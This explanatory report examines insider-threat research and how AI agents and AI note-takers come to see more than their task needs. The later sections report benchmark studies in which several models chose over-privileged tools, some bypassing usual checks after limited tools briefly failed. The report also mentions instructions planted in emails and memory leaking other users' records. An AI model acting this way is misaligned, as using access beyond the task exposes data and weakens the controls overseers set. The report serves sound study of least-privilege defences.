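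Hanssen kept those permissions after the FBI had lost confidence in him. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had removed him from his unit partly because he could not handle classified information properly. The FBI then sent him to the State Department as a liaison officer for six years. During that posting, in 1999, he offered his services to Russian intelligence again, and he relied heavily on the case system for what he sold.

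He also used it to find out whether anyone suspected him. TIME reported that he searched for his own name and for spy jargon such as "dead drop", a hiding place for passing material, and ran more than twenty searches on Bill and Hillary Clinton. The commission could count those searches afterwards, so the system had evidently kept a record that nobody was reading. Hanssen told investigators that only a full examination of his finances could have exposed him, according to Fox News' *U.S. Security Study FBI Fails to Require Money Disclosures by Agents*. He was probably wrong, since anyone reviewing the record would have had reason to question an FBI agent who repeatedly searched the case files for his own name.

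The bureau struggled to keep the database closed even after his arrest in February 2001. After the September 11 attacks, senior officials often lifted its access restrictions, which had apparently slowed the investigation. They did so essentially without involving the branch responsible for security, according to the commission's findings as reported in Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002).

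Hanssen's case weakens any explanation of excess access based on the low status of support staff. He had been a unit chief, so his colleagues had no reason to overlook him, yet his excess access was at least as dangerous as Teixeira's.

### Counting the cases

CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service studied insider cases more systematically. The researchers searched news and court databases, added computer-fraud cases that the Secret Service had investigated, and kept those in which a current or former employee or contractor had intentionally misused access. They traced each incident backwards from the harm, answering several hundred questions about the person and the method. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) covered banks and other financial firms. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005)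 covered sabotage in industries that the government considers critical.

Herbig's study comes from PERSEREC, a US defence centre that researches whom the government can trust with secrets. It covers Americans convicted of espionage or related crimes. It also includes people against whom there was clear evidence of espionage, but who defected, died or made a plea bargain before they could be convicted of it. Herbig relied mainly on published material such as press accounts and books.

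| Study | Sample | Share in technical or support roles |
|---|---|---|
| Randazzo and colleagues | 23 incidents by 26 insiders, 1996–2002 | 23% in technical posts |
| Keeney and colleagues | 49 incidents of sabotage, 1996–2002 | 86% in technical posts |
| Herbig | 209 people, 1947–2015 | 21% in general or technical work, 15% in administrative or functional support |

The two CERT figures come from the same team, years and methods, but they differ because they cover different crimes. Fifteen of the 23 banking incidents were fraud, and in 87% of the incidents the insider used simple, legitimate commands. Sabotage usually takes more skill, and technicians carried out all four cases of it in the banking sample. A later presentation by Carnegie Mellon University (2006), based on 116 cases, describes the typical fraudster as a current employee in a non-technical, non-management job, logged in under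 their own name during working hours. Many of those people would also count as support staff if the term includes clerks. Neither CERT percentage applies directly to a technician who reads too much and leaks information, because Keeney and colleagues left out cases where the main aim was to steal information.

Herbig's categories also make support staff hard to count. A further 29% of her 209 offenders worked in communications or intelligence, a heading that could cover both an analyst who needs to understand a message and a radio operator who only passes it on. Depending on which jobs count as support, the share could be as low as 15%, if only administrative and functional staff are included, or as high as 64%.

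Her data do show that people without official access can get information through someone who has it. Sixty-two of the 209 had no security clearance when they began, and 21 of those worked with an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, who had jobs in a bookshop and a bank, spied for Cuba for three decades with her husband, who joined the State Department in 1985. He memorised information, took notes or brought documents home overnight, and she transcribed the material.

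Of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied, 59% were former staff. Nine in ten of all the saboteurs had started their jobs with administrator or other privileged access, but only 43% still had authorised access when they attacked. In about a quarter of the cases, the employer had never switched off a departed worker's access. Other saboteurs got back in through a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created.

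### Why caught cases give no rate

Technicians carried out 86% of the known sabotage, but this doesn't show how likely a technician is to become a saboteur, because nobody counted the technicians who did nothing wrong. The evidence on servants has the same gap, since nobody counted the households that employed them and lost nothing.

Herbig's figures on sex show how much the number of people with access can affect a comparison between groups. Men outnumber women among her offenders by more than ten to one, but she also cites an estimate that four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets. A man with access was therefore perhaps two and a half times as likely as a woman with access to appear in her data. This figure is rough, because the estimate dates from 2012 and the cases go back to 1947. None of the three studies includes a comparable estimate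 for support staff.

How cases are detected skews the samples further. Victims mostly discovered sabotage when a system failed or behaved oddly. Reading and copying files breaks nothing, so quiet leakers are probably underrepresented in the records. Employers may also leave incidents unreported for fear of bad publicity. Randazzo and colleagues state that their study "can say nothing about cases not known or reported", and Herbig thinks there are undoubtedly more spies than the public record contains.

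The risk from wide access can still be large when betrayal is rare. If *n* people have a given level of access, each has a probability *p* of misusing it in a year, and each would then expose *d* files, the expected annual loss is

$$L = n \times p \times d$$

Suppose a firm has 500 clerks who can each open 200 files and five administrators who can each open 100,000. Each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking every file they can open. The expected annual loss is 100 files from the clerks and 500 from the administrators. Across many such firms, investigators would catch about a hundred clerks for every administrator, so anyone who judged risk by counting culprits would focus on the wrong group. The administrators are as trustworthy as the clerks, but their leaks do more damage because they have wider access.

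In practice, *p* and *d* are not fully independent. People can only leak secrets they can reach, and access to many secrets may tempt the curious or attract a foreign recruiter, as the secretaries' posts did in Bonn. Teixeira's reading habits suggest that access can make a person want to see more. These studies can't show how common that is, because they don't include a comparison group of similar people with narrower access.

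### From human insiders to software

Herbig lists five conditions for espionage: an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of inner restraint, and outside controls that don't work. Opportunity and weak controls can carry over to an AI agent almost unchanged. An agent with its user's permissions can, like Hanssen, search widely without hacking anything. Because it fetches documents for itself, a need-to-know rule that relies on someone handing them over will fail, as it did with Teixeira. Standing access is as much a risk with an agent as with a former employee.

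The motives found in studies of human insiders don't carry over to AI agents. In Keeney and colleagues' sample, revenge played a part in 84% of incidents, and a specific event such as a dismissal or a dispute set off 92%. Money was a motive for 28% of Herbig's most recent group of spies, and divided loyalties for 22%. An agent has no debts and isn't passed over for promotion. Studies of people cannot settle whether a model could develop something that works like a motive. Their figures also give no reason to expect agents to betray an employer as often as people do, or less often.

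AI agents lack the motives of human insiders, but some familiar safeguards also don't work on them. The prospect of prison may deter a clerk, and a bank statement may expose a spy. Four-fifths of the saboteurs had already worried somebody by arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing poor work. Software shows none of these signs, so keeping and reviewing a record of what an agent opens matters more than it would for a person.

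Both CERT studies also cover only intentional misuse, which leaves out much of what could go wrong with an agent. The agent might send a file to the wrong person, or follow an instruction that an outsider planted in an email. The closest human parallel to the planted instruction is perhaps the spies without clearance who used an accomplice's access, although the accomplice usually knew what was going on.

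The remedy that transfers best to AI agents is to limit each account to what its job requires, which doesn't depend on predicting who will misuse access. Teixeira's unit could have barred a maintenance account from opening intelligence reports without suspecting him of anything, and an organisation can restrict an agent's access in the same way before it has any view on what the agent might do.

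## Do people speak more freely when the listener is a machine?

Narrow permissions can keep an agent out of a folder, but they don't limit what people say in a meeting it attends. If people relax in front of software as Goffman's diners relaxed in front of maids, an AI note-taker will pick up remarks that nobody would have made with a visitor present. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, mostly by having people answer personal questions from a computer. The best-known early experiment supported it, but most of the newer evidence does not.

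### The virtual interviewer

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist ads to talk to an animated woman on a screen. The virtual interviewer opened with small talk, asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful questions such as what the person was most proud of. Experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a human operator chose the interviewer's responses in some sessions and software chose them in the rest. This design separates the effect of what participants believed from the effect of who or what was actually choosing the responses.

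Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer's disapproval and how far they had presented themselves in a flattering light (impression management). People who believed the interviewer was automated averaged 16.54 on fear of disapproval, against 18.61 for those who believed a human was in control. They also averaged lower on impression management, at 56.29 against 59.76. Whether a human or software was really in control made no detectable difference to either score.

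The paper reports the gap in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its own test statistic implies a gap about half that size:

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{df}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{4.90}{130}} \approx 0.39$$

The reported gap in impression management was similar, at 0.37. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the researchers had dropped well over a third of the people they recruited. They dropped some because those people had not believed what the experimenters told them about who was in control. Dropping people for that reason can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

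Neither questionnaire measured what people actually revealed, but a journal article led by Gale Lucas addressed this. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reported that people also disclosed more openly when they thought they were speaking only to the computer.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the same machine, and the only difference was whether a person was supposedly listening in. One participant complained about the people in the other room: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." So the result is about a hidden human audience at least as much as about machines. People usually read a workplace note-taker's notes too, but only later, and Gratch and colleagues describe older research suggesting that people worry less about later readers. In one survey method, respondents write down an answer and seal it in an envelope so the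 interviewer never sees it. They answer more honestly than they would aloud, even though they know somebody will eventually open the envelope. A 1996 review of computer questionnaires by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler similarly described an impression that answers "disappear" into the computer. If meetings work the same way, a transcript that colleagues will read later inhibits people less than an extra colleague in the room.

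### Politeness towards a computer

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who studied how people use media, argued that people respond to computers socially without meaning to, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. On that view, people should be somewhat guarded in front of an AI note-taker, as they would be with a stranger taking notes.

In a well-known experiment from 1994, with ten people in each condition, a desktop computer taught participants facts about American culture, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though people were sparing the first machine's feelings. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, participants denied doing so when interviewers asked.

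In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. One possible reason is that people now assume computers share data, so they may have been polite on both machines. Heyselaar's own explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, any guardedness in front of AI note-takers should fade as the tools become ordinary office equipment.

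People who respond socially to a machine don't necessarily hold back, either. People tend to confide in those who confide in them. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) reviews several studies that found people told a chatbot more when it first told them something about itself.

### Newer results on chatbots

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments that compared an artificial partner with a human one who did the task equally well. In the nine studies that measured self-disclosure, people disclosed on average 0.025 standard deviations more to the machine (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). This interval allows for a small average effect in either direction, but not one as large as the 2014 result. The data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference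 as if there was one. The pooled experiments appeared between 2003 and 2024, so many used artificial partners much cruder than today's language models.

The same analysis found that people were less generous towards artificial partners, felt less moral concern and had a weaker sense that somebody was there. Although they treated the machine as less of a person, they didn't confide in it more. This counts against the idea that a listener's lower standing is enough to make people speak more freely.

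Some recent experiments point the other way. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor typing messages and 3.85 with a chatbot. The chatbot scored 0.59 standard deviations below the doctor in person, but its gap with the typing doctor could have been chance. Many people in the typing-doctor group also seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine, since their average agreement that they were was 5.12 out of 7. The study is therefore better evidence that people prefer a doctor in the room than that they distrust software, and it measured only intentions in an imagined conversation.

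*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that recorded what people actually wrote. In it, 22 people chatted with two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. They wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that both were bots. The topics were mild, such as work and personal goals, and gave people little reason to fear judgement.

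People may also disclose more to a machine as they become familiar with it. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks and disclosed more as the sessions went on. Most of the other experiments involve one short encounter, so their results could understate how much employees tell a system they use every day.

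Cox acknowledges that the findings conflict, and thinks fear of judgement explains much of the disagreement. One study in the review found that people were more willing to admit shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. If Cox is right, people speak more freely to a machine when the subject is embarrassing and the machine doesn't seem too much like a person. This is no reason to expect them to be more open about a supplier's prices.

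### Talking in front of a recorder

In nearly all this research, people talk to the machine. There appear to be almost no controlled studies of how a machine recording a meeting changes what colleagues say to one another.

The closest study is *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), in which an AI co-host joined half-hour video meetings of American students. The co-host had its own tile on the screen, announced that it would observe the conversation, and privately asked quieter members how the meeting was going. Forty students met with it and 28 without it. None of the 18 students interviewed after dealing with it reported bad feelings about its presence. One recalled that "it was just kind of there" and didn't think about it until it sent a message. The student expected to give it a very honest answer "because it's an inanimate being".

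These remarks fit the idea that people overlook a machine, but the students had no jobs at stake, and the researchers didn't measure how candid the students were with one another. The researchers also recorded the group discussions, so the study has no unrecorded meetings for comparison. One student warned that in a workplace, a boss who disliked someone could use the speaking-time data against them.

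Workers seem to worry about being judged when software comments on a meeting as it happens. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI prompts about whether a discussion was meeting its goals, six of eleven participants feared that the AI would judge them and call them out for straying off topic. A silent note-taker gives people fewer reminders that it is there and less cause for that fear.

*AutoMeet* (2025) surveyed 41 people in automotive engineering on whether they would let software record their meetings to produce minutes. Most would, provided the recording was used for nothing else and then deleted. The most common objection was that meetings contain personal or confidential information. The survey measured what people would accept, and people who accept being recorded may still talk differently during the meeting.

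The commercial evidence is harder to use. Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, reports that junior staff speak nearly as often as managers when AI is present. According to The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, women in such meetings contributed about 9% more than men, whereas other studies have found them speaking 25% less. The company and its researchers suspect that people watch their words when they know software is capturing them. If so, people are still aware of the machine when they speak. But the comparison is between one firm's customers and the participants in other studies, and teams that choose a note-taker may already have run fairer meetings.

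There is better evidence from medicine. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of video cameras, though at lower rates than in front of a human observer.

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Seven described patients who would speak openly only under certain conditions when a scribe was in use. Ten said the notes included things that weren't meant to be there, such as casual remarks about family members. Patients in the same clinic could guard what they had worried about disclosing and chat freely about everything else. These are the doctors' impressions, and the researchers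 did not count what patients said with and without the scribe.

Some people never forget that they are being recorded. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes how its author, who communicates through a speech device, kept a log of conversations for seven months to train a personalised AI version. To complain about a neighbour to a friend, the author switched to an old notes app that wasn't part of the log. Someone who maintains a recorder and knows what it keeps is unusually likely to remember that it is there.

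### Why might people relax?

People might speak freely because they think the machine doesn't understand them. British investigators reportedly made a similar assumption about the valet Bazna. The 2014 experiment counts against this explanation. The experimenters told people in the automated condition that the software used speech recognition to understand them, and those people were still less afraid. Believing that a machine doesn't understand may have been reasonable with an old tape recorder, but it is hard to believe of a program that emails an accurate summary after every meeting.

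People might instead think the machine won't judge them. For embarrassing conversations, this explanation has the best support, which comes from the 2014 experiment and the studies Cox reviews. Even there the evidence is shaky, because Alsaad and colleagues asked people directly how uninhibited they felt and found no significant difference between the chatbot and either kind of doctor.

People might also speak freely because they forget the machine is there. This seems the most likely explanation for a quiet note-taker, and it would fit the New Jersey dismissal meeting, where the people who stayed on the call are unlikely to have thought that a transcription program couldn't follow English. But the direct evidence is limited to one student's recollection and some stray remarks in medical notes. Forgetting also doesn't depend on contempt for the machine, since people could forget a silent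 human minute-taker too.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could recruit real work teams, with their employers' agreement, and have them discuss a task involving a confidential price, a colleague's mistake and an unpopular manager. Everyone would consent beforehand to the researchers recording some meetings without further notice, so that the possibility of being recorded was the same for everyone. Coders who didn't know each meeting's condition would count the sensitive remarks in every ten-minute period.

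One set of teams would use an ordinary AI note-taker in their meetings, and each of the others would use the same software with one of the changes below.

| Change | If people think it doesn't understand | If people think it won't judge | If people forget it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams first see an accurate summary it made of another meeting | More guarded throughout | No change | More guarded briefly |
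| Teams see that summary and learn that the software will also assess each speaker | No further change | More guarded throughout | More guarded briefly |
| A voice announces every ten minutes that it is recording | No change | No change | More guarded after each announcement |

Researchers should compare the second row with the first, because teams in both would already know that the software could follow a conversation. They would need about 100 meetings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. They would have to count meetings rather than people, because one indiscreet colleague encourages another.

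Two more groups would meet, one with a silent human note-taker from outside the team and one with no note-taker. If teams were as indiscreet in front of the human as in front of the software, the problem would be quiet observers in general, and calling the software a tool would explain very little of the indiscretion.

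## How do AI agents come to see more than their task needs?

An AI agent takes in what people say in front of it, and if it has access to mail and files, it can also read things that people wrote years earlier, when nobody expected software to search them. How much it sees depends on which accounts it uses, how its software fetches information and what it keeps.

### Booking a trip

Suppose Priya, a finance manager, asks an AI assistant to book her travel to a conference in Lisbon. The assistant needs three items: the conference dates, the company's travel policy and her passport details. It uses her account, which gives it access to 12,000 messages and files. It searches for words such as "Lisbon" and "travel", reads 40 items, including the three it needs, and saves all 40 in its memory.

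| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excess reach (*R* minus *N*) | 12,000 − 3 | 11,997 items |
| Excess reading (*S* minus *N*) | 40 − 3 | 37 items |
| Excess retention (*K* minus *N*) | 40 − 3 | 37 items |
| Shortfall (*N* minus *R*) | 3 − 3 | 0 items |

Because the shortfall is zero, Priya gets the right flights and has no reason to ask about the other 37 items. One of them might be a message from a colleague who can't travel because he is having cancer treatment.

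Reducing one of these figures doesn't necessarily reduce the others. If Priya limited the assistant to a folder of 300 travel documents that included the three it needs, excess reach would fall to 297, but the assistant might still read 40 items. If the assistant instead erased its memory after making the booking, excess retention would fall to zero, but excess reach would stay at 11,997.

### Borrowed and shared accounts

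An assistant like Priya's usually gets access when the user signs in to a mail or file service and approves the connection. The service issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's software sends with every request. The service checks the token but has no information about the task, so it will return anything the token covers, which is often everything the user can open.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one project. This requires two read-only functions. If the user connects the assistant with an older, broader type of access token, it gets about 40 functions, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every project the user can open. GitHub also offers narrower tokens, but the user's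 next task might be to fix some code, which requires permission to write, and the one after that might involve another project. A user who doesn't want to set up a new token each time has a good reason to choose the broad one.

A *service account* belongs to a program instead of a person. If several teams use an agent through the same service account, that account needs access to everything any of them might ask for. If ten teams each need a different 200 files, the account must be able to open all 2,000, so during any one team's task the agent has access to at least 1,800 files it doesn't need. Unless the agent's software separately checks who is asking, employees can also use the agent to get files that they can't open with their own logins. The file server's log may show only the service account, which makes it hard to find out who asked.

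Excess access also grows over time. Once the assistant has booked Priya's trip, it no longer needs anything, so *N* is empty. If she leaves the assistant connected for another 250 working days and her account gains 50 items a day, it will be able to reach 24,500 items, all of them excess.

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) gives some idea of how common standing access is. 1Password sells products that control this kind of access, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Its online survey, from 26 May to 3 June 2026, covered 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security and half developers. Forty percent of the developers said they gave agents access that nobody revoked when the task ended. Companies also can't switch off accounts they don't know about, and a third of the IT and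 security staff had no idea how many agents and other non-human accounts their company was using.

The survey claims that agents were accessing unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that they accessed roughly twice as many categories of data, such as HR records, as their companies had approved. The second figure doesn't measure how many files the agents opened. Both figures are weaker evidence than the one about developers' own habits, because they depend on what employees believed agents were doing, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about that. The survey also sampled people, so several respondents may have described the same company.

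### Search and whole files

Search lets an agent use permissions that a person has never used. Many systems prepare documents for search by splitting them into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent searches, the system converts the query in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's and puts them in the agent's context window.

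A well-built system leaves out passages that the user isn't allowed to open, but it won't leave out a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake in 2019. Any employee could have opened that spreadsheet, but only if they knew it existed or came across it. An agent searching for "pay bands" can find it within seconds, even if the user only wanted the published salary range for a job advert.

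Microsoft lets companies hide whole SharePoint sites, which hold shared files, from its AI assistant, Copilot, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). This setting suggests that agents do bring up forgotten files, but it doesn't show how often.

The article is mainly about an incident in early 2026 in which Copilot used confidential email in its answers. Reports of it were accurate, but the error was limited. Companies can label messages as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them. A coding error let Copilot process labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, but apparently not in other folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. It is unclear how long the error had existed before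 anyone reported it.

The companies had set the policy to control what Copilot could process, but in its defence Microsoft addressed only whether any person saw too much. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the users had written these messages themselves.

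The incident also does not fit well with the idea that agents see too much because organisations treat them as tools. These companies had decided what Copilot should not read and had recorded that decision in a setting, which is how an organisation treats a party rather than a tool. Copilot read the messages anyway because the software was faulty.

When an agent finds the right document, it often loads all of it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, points out that files usually have no access rules of their own, unlike databases, which can restrict particular rows and columns. An agent that can open a file can therefore read all of it. An agent asked for the latest reply in an email thread can also load two years of earlier messages quoted underneath.

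Configuration files are a particular worry. When a developer asks an agent which network port a program uses, the agent needs one number from the file, but the file may also hold the database password. In the 1Password survey, 25% of respondents said they wrote passwords, keys or similar credentials directly into code, scripts or configuration files.

Loading whole documents can make sense because a clause on page 3 of a contract may depend on a definition on page 40, and an agent that sees only page 3 could give a wrong answer. Splitting documents into smaller pieces can reduce how much unneeded text the agent reads, but it can also leave out text the agent needs.

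### Staying on the call

An agent that records meetings can keep recording after its job is done. In September 2024, Otter.ai recorded a Zoom call between the engineer Alex Bilzerian and a venture-capital firm. *AI assistants are ratting you out for badmouthing your coworkers* (Lake, 2024) reports that the program then emailed him a transcript that included hours of the investors' private conversation from after he had logged off. Bilzerian said they had discussed "strategic failures and cooked metrics". The investors apologised profusely, but he abandoned the deal.

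For the investors, the meeting with Bilzerian ended when he left. Otter.ai's program had no cue that it was over and kept recording for as long as they stayed on the call. According to UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026), it then sent the transcript to everyone on the invitation. Otter.ai responded that users have full control over their settings. The relevant settings here were when the recording stopped and who received the transcript. If the program's task was to record the meeting with Bilzerian, everything it recorded after he left was more than the task needed, and sending the transcript to everyone invited leaked it.

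The story is Bilzerian's own account, but it closely resembles the New Jersey lawsuit's allegations about the dismissal meeting. It also fits the suggestion that people forget a quiet recorder is there. UC Today's article describes being unobtrusive as a meeting assistant's whole appeal.

Checking the list of participants would not always reveal an AI note-taker. Law firm Baird Holm's article *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Granola, another note-taking company. The complaint alleges that Granola's software captures sound directly from a user's computer, so no extra participant appears on the call.

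Chat channels create a similar problem. An agent that answers questions in a channel may receive every new message, because its software has to check which ones are meant for it. If it can also fetch the channel's history, it can read what people wrote before it joined. A team that adds an agent to answer questions about holidays may therefore also give it access to three years of arguments about clients.

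### What the agent keeps

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that revoking an agent's access to a folder doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Some agents load saved facts or summaries again in later tasks, and other copies may remain in search indexes or on the supplier's servers.

An agent's memory can also carry information from one person to another. Lahjouji and Colaco describe research in which agents revealed stored records that belonged to other users. They found that no surveyed method meets the need to delete or revoke data already written to memory. Deleting the original message may leave behind a summary the agent saved, or a numerical version in a search index from which an attacker can recover some of the text.

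Customers may not know what their supplier keeps. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that professionals worry most about not knowing where note-takers store data and for how long. Some technology companies resell the data or use confidential transcripts to train their models.

Otter.ai faces a lawsuit over similar allegations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California allowed several claims to continue, including one alleging that the company kept and used conversations for its own purposes, such as developing AI models. The judge has not decided whether this is true. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the same ruling dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access.

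An organisation may have good reasons to keep some of these records, as the log of Hanssen's searches showed. But a log can list which files an agent opened without storing another copy of their contents.

### Choosing a more powerful function

An agent with several ways to do a job may choose one that gives it more power than it needs. For example, it could look for a free afternoon with a function that reads only the calendar, or with one that searches the calendar, mail and files.

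Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 invented scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a task and six functions, any of which could complete the task alone. Three functions had limited privileges and three had broader ones. In one scenario, the model had to change an employee's reporting manager. It could use the normal HR system or write directly to the staff database, bypassing the usual checks.

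The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful function while a less powerful one that would have worked remained untried. In their notation, a model that picks function $t_h$ at step $i$ has chosen badly if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \quad \text{with} \quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

Here $U_i$ is the set of suitable functions that the model has not yet ruled out, and $p$ is a function's level of privilege. The researchers made the limited functions fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to see how the model responded. The model had up to five turns.

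Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all the scenarios on eight models, seven of them from the original study (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They also counted how often a model used a powerful function at any point, including after it had tried all three limited ones.

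| Model | Over-privileged choice, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choice, rerun | Any use of a powerful function, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | not tested | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
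| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The last column matters because each limited function worked on the second attempt. Kimi K2.5 usually tried the limited functions first, so it scored fairly well on the original measure, but it still used a powerful function in 87.3% of scenarios when a retry would have been enough. Llama's results differ so much between the two studies that neither figure reliably predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

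Failures seem to cause most of these choices, at least in the two smaller Qwen models. When every function worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful one in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. The researchers did not run that comparison on the five larger models. In the original study, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful function immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one limited function in 13, and after trying two in 35.

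Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates, partly because it typically tried each limited function once, then stopped and reported the failures. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks in the rerun.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training, over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes some sense, because changing an employee's manager is a proper request, and the mistake lies in how the model carries it out.

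Another benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), found that models made a different mistake when a request involved several targets. They tended to choose one function that covered all of them, though they could have used a narrow function several times.

These studies measure misuse of power in general, not just how much an agent reads. Only 99 of the 544 scenarios were about accessing or exposing too much data, and in those the original study's rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B. The other scenarios involved actions such as using administrator powers or making permanent changes, which don't necessarily expose the model to any extra text. All the scenarios were simulations, and companies have since released newer models. The results show that some models will use excess access without an attacker prompting them to, but the percentages don't measure how often agents do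 so in real offices.

### Harmless items that add up

Suppose the 40 items Priya's assistant read include a Lisbon hotel booking for the finance director, a calendar entry for a call with a bank that arranges company takeovers, and a request to translate employment contracts into Portuguese. Nobody marked any of them confidential, but together they suggest that the company is about to buy a Portuguese business.

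Lahjouji and Colaco call this kind of disclosure *compositional leakage*. It can happen when one agent combines information from several steps of a task, or when several agents share the information each has. Checking permissions one item at a time won't prevent it, because each item is acceptable on its own.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of items. Among *k* items there are

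$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs. The three items the assistant needed make three pairs, and the 40 it read make 780. Nearly all of those pairs mean nothing, but a language model can compare them far more quickly than a person reading through the same mailbox.

Counting excess items can miss this risk. The planned takeover isn't written down in any of the files, so it doesn't appear in *R*, *S* or *K*. Even an agent that reads only what it needs could infer a secret, as could a travel agent who booked flights for the finance director and the company's lawyers.

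Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Lahjouji and Colaco found benchmarks for databases, document searches, memory and messages between agents, but none that tested an agent across all of these under a single privacy policy. An agent could pass every test and still leak information by reading it from a database, saving it to memory and later sending it to another agent.

### Tool status, convenience or old mistakes?

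To separate the possible causes, it helps to ask what access a company would give a person it hired for the same job. Call that set *H*. If it includes everything the task needs and lies within what the agent can reach, excess reach has two parts:

$$|R| - |N| = (|R| - |H|) + (|H| - |N|)$$

Suppose Priya would have let a temporary assistant open 2,000 items in her travel folders and calendar. The assistant would have had access to 1,997 items the task didn't need, compared with 11,997 for the agent. Treating the agent as a tool can explain at most the 10,000 extra items that come from using software instead of a person. It may explain fewer, because connecting software to a whole account is also easier than choosing folders for it.

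*H* can be large. Some executives let a human assistant open their entire mailbox, and new employees often get access to shared drives full of old files. Much of this excess existed before AI agents did. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2022 study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. They also cite a vendor's 2023 analysis, which found that people and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions. Some unused permissions exist for emergencies, but those are unlikely to account for the other 99%. Old mistakes therefore probably explain much of what agents can reach through inherited permissions and search.

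Convenience is also a major reason agents see more than their task needs. In the 1Password survey, 65% of developers said their employers expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so. Asking people to approve each action doesn't necessarily make them think about it. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who approve nearly every request may have stopped reading them.

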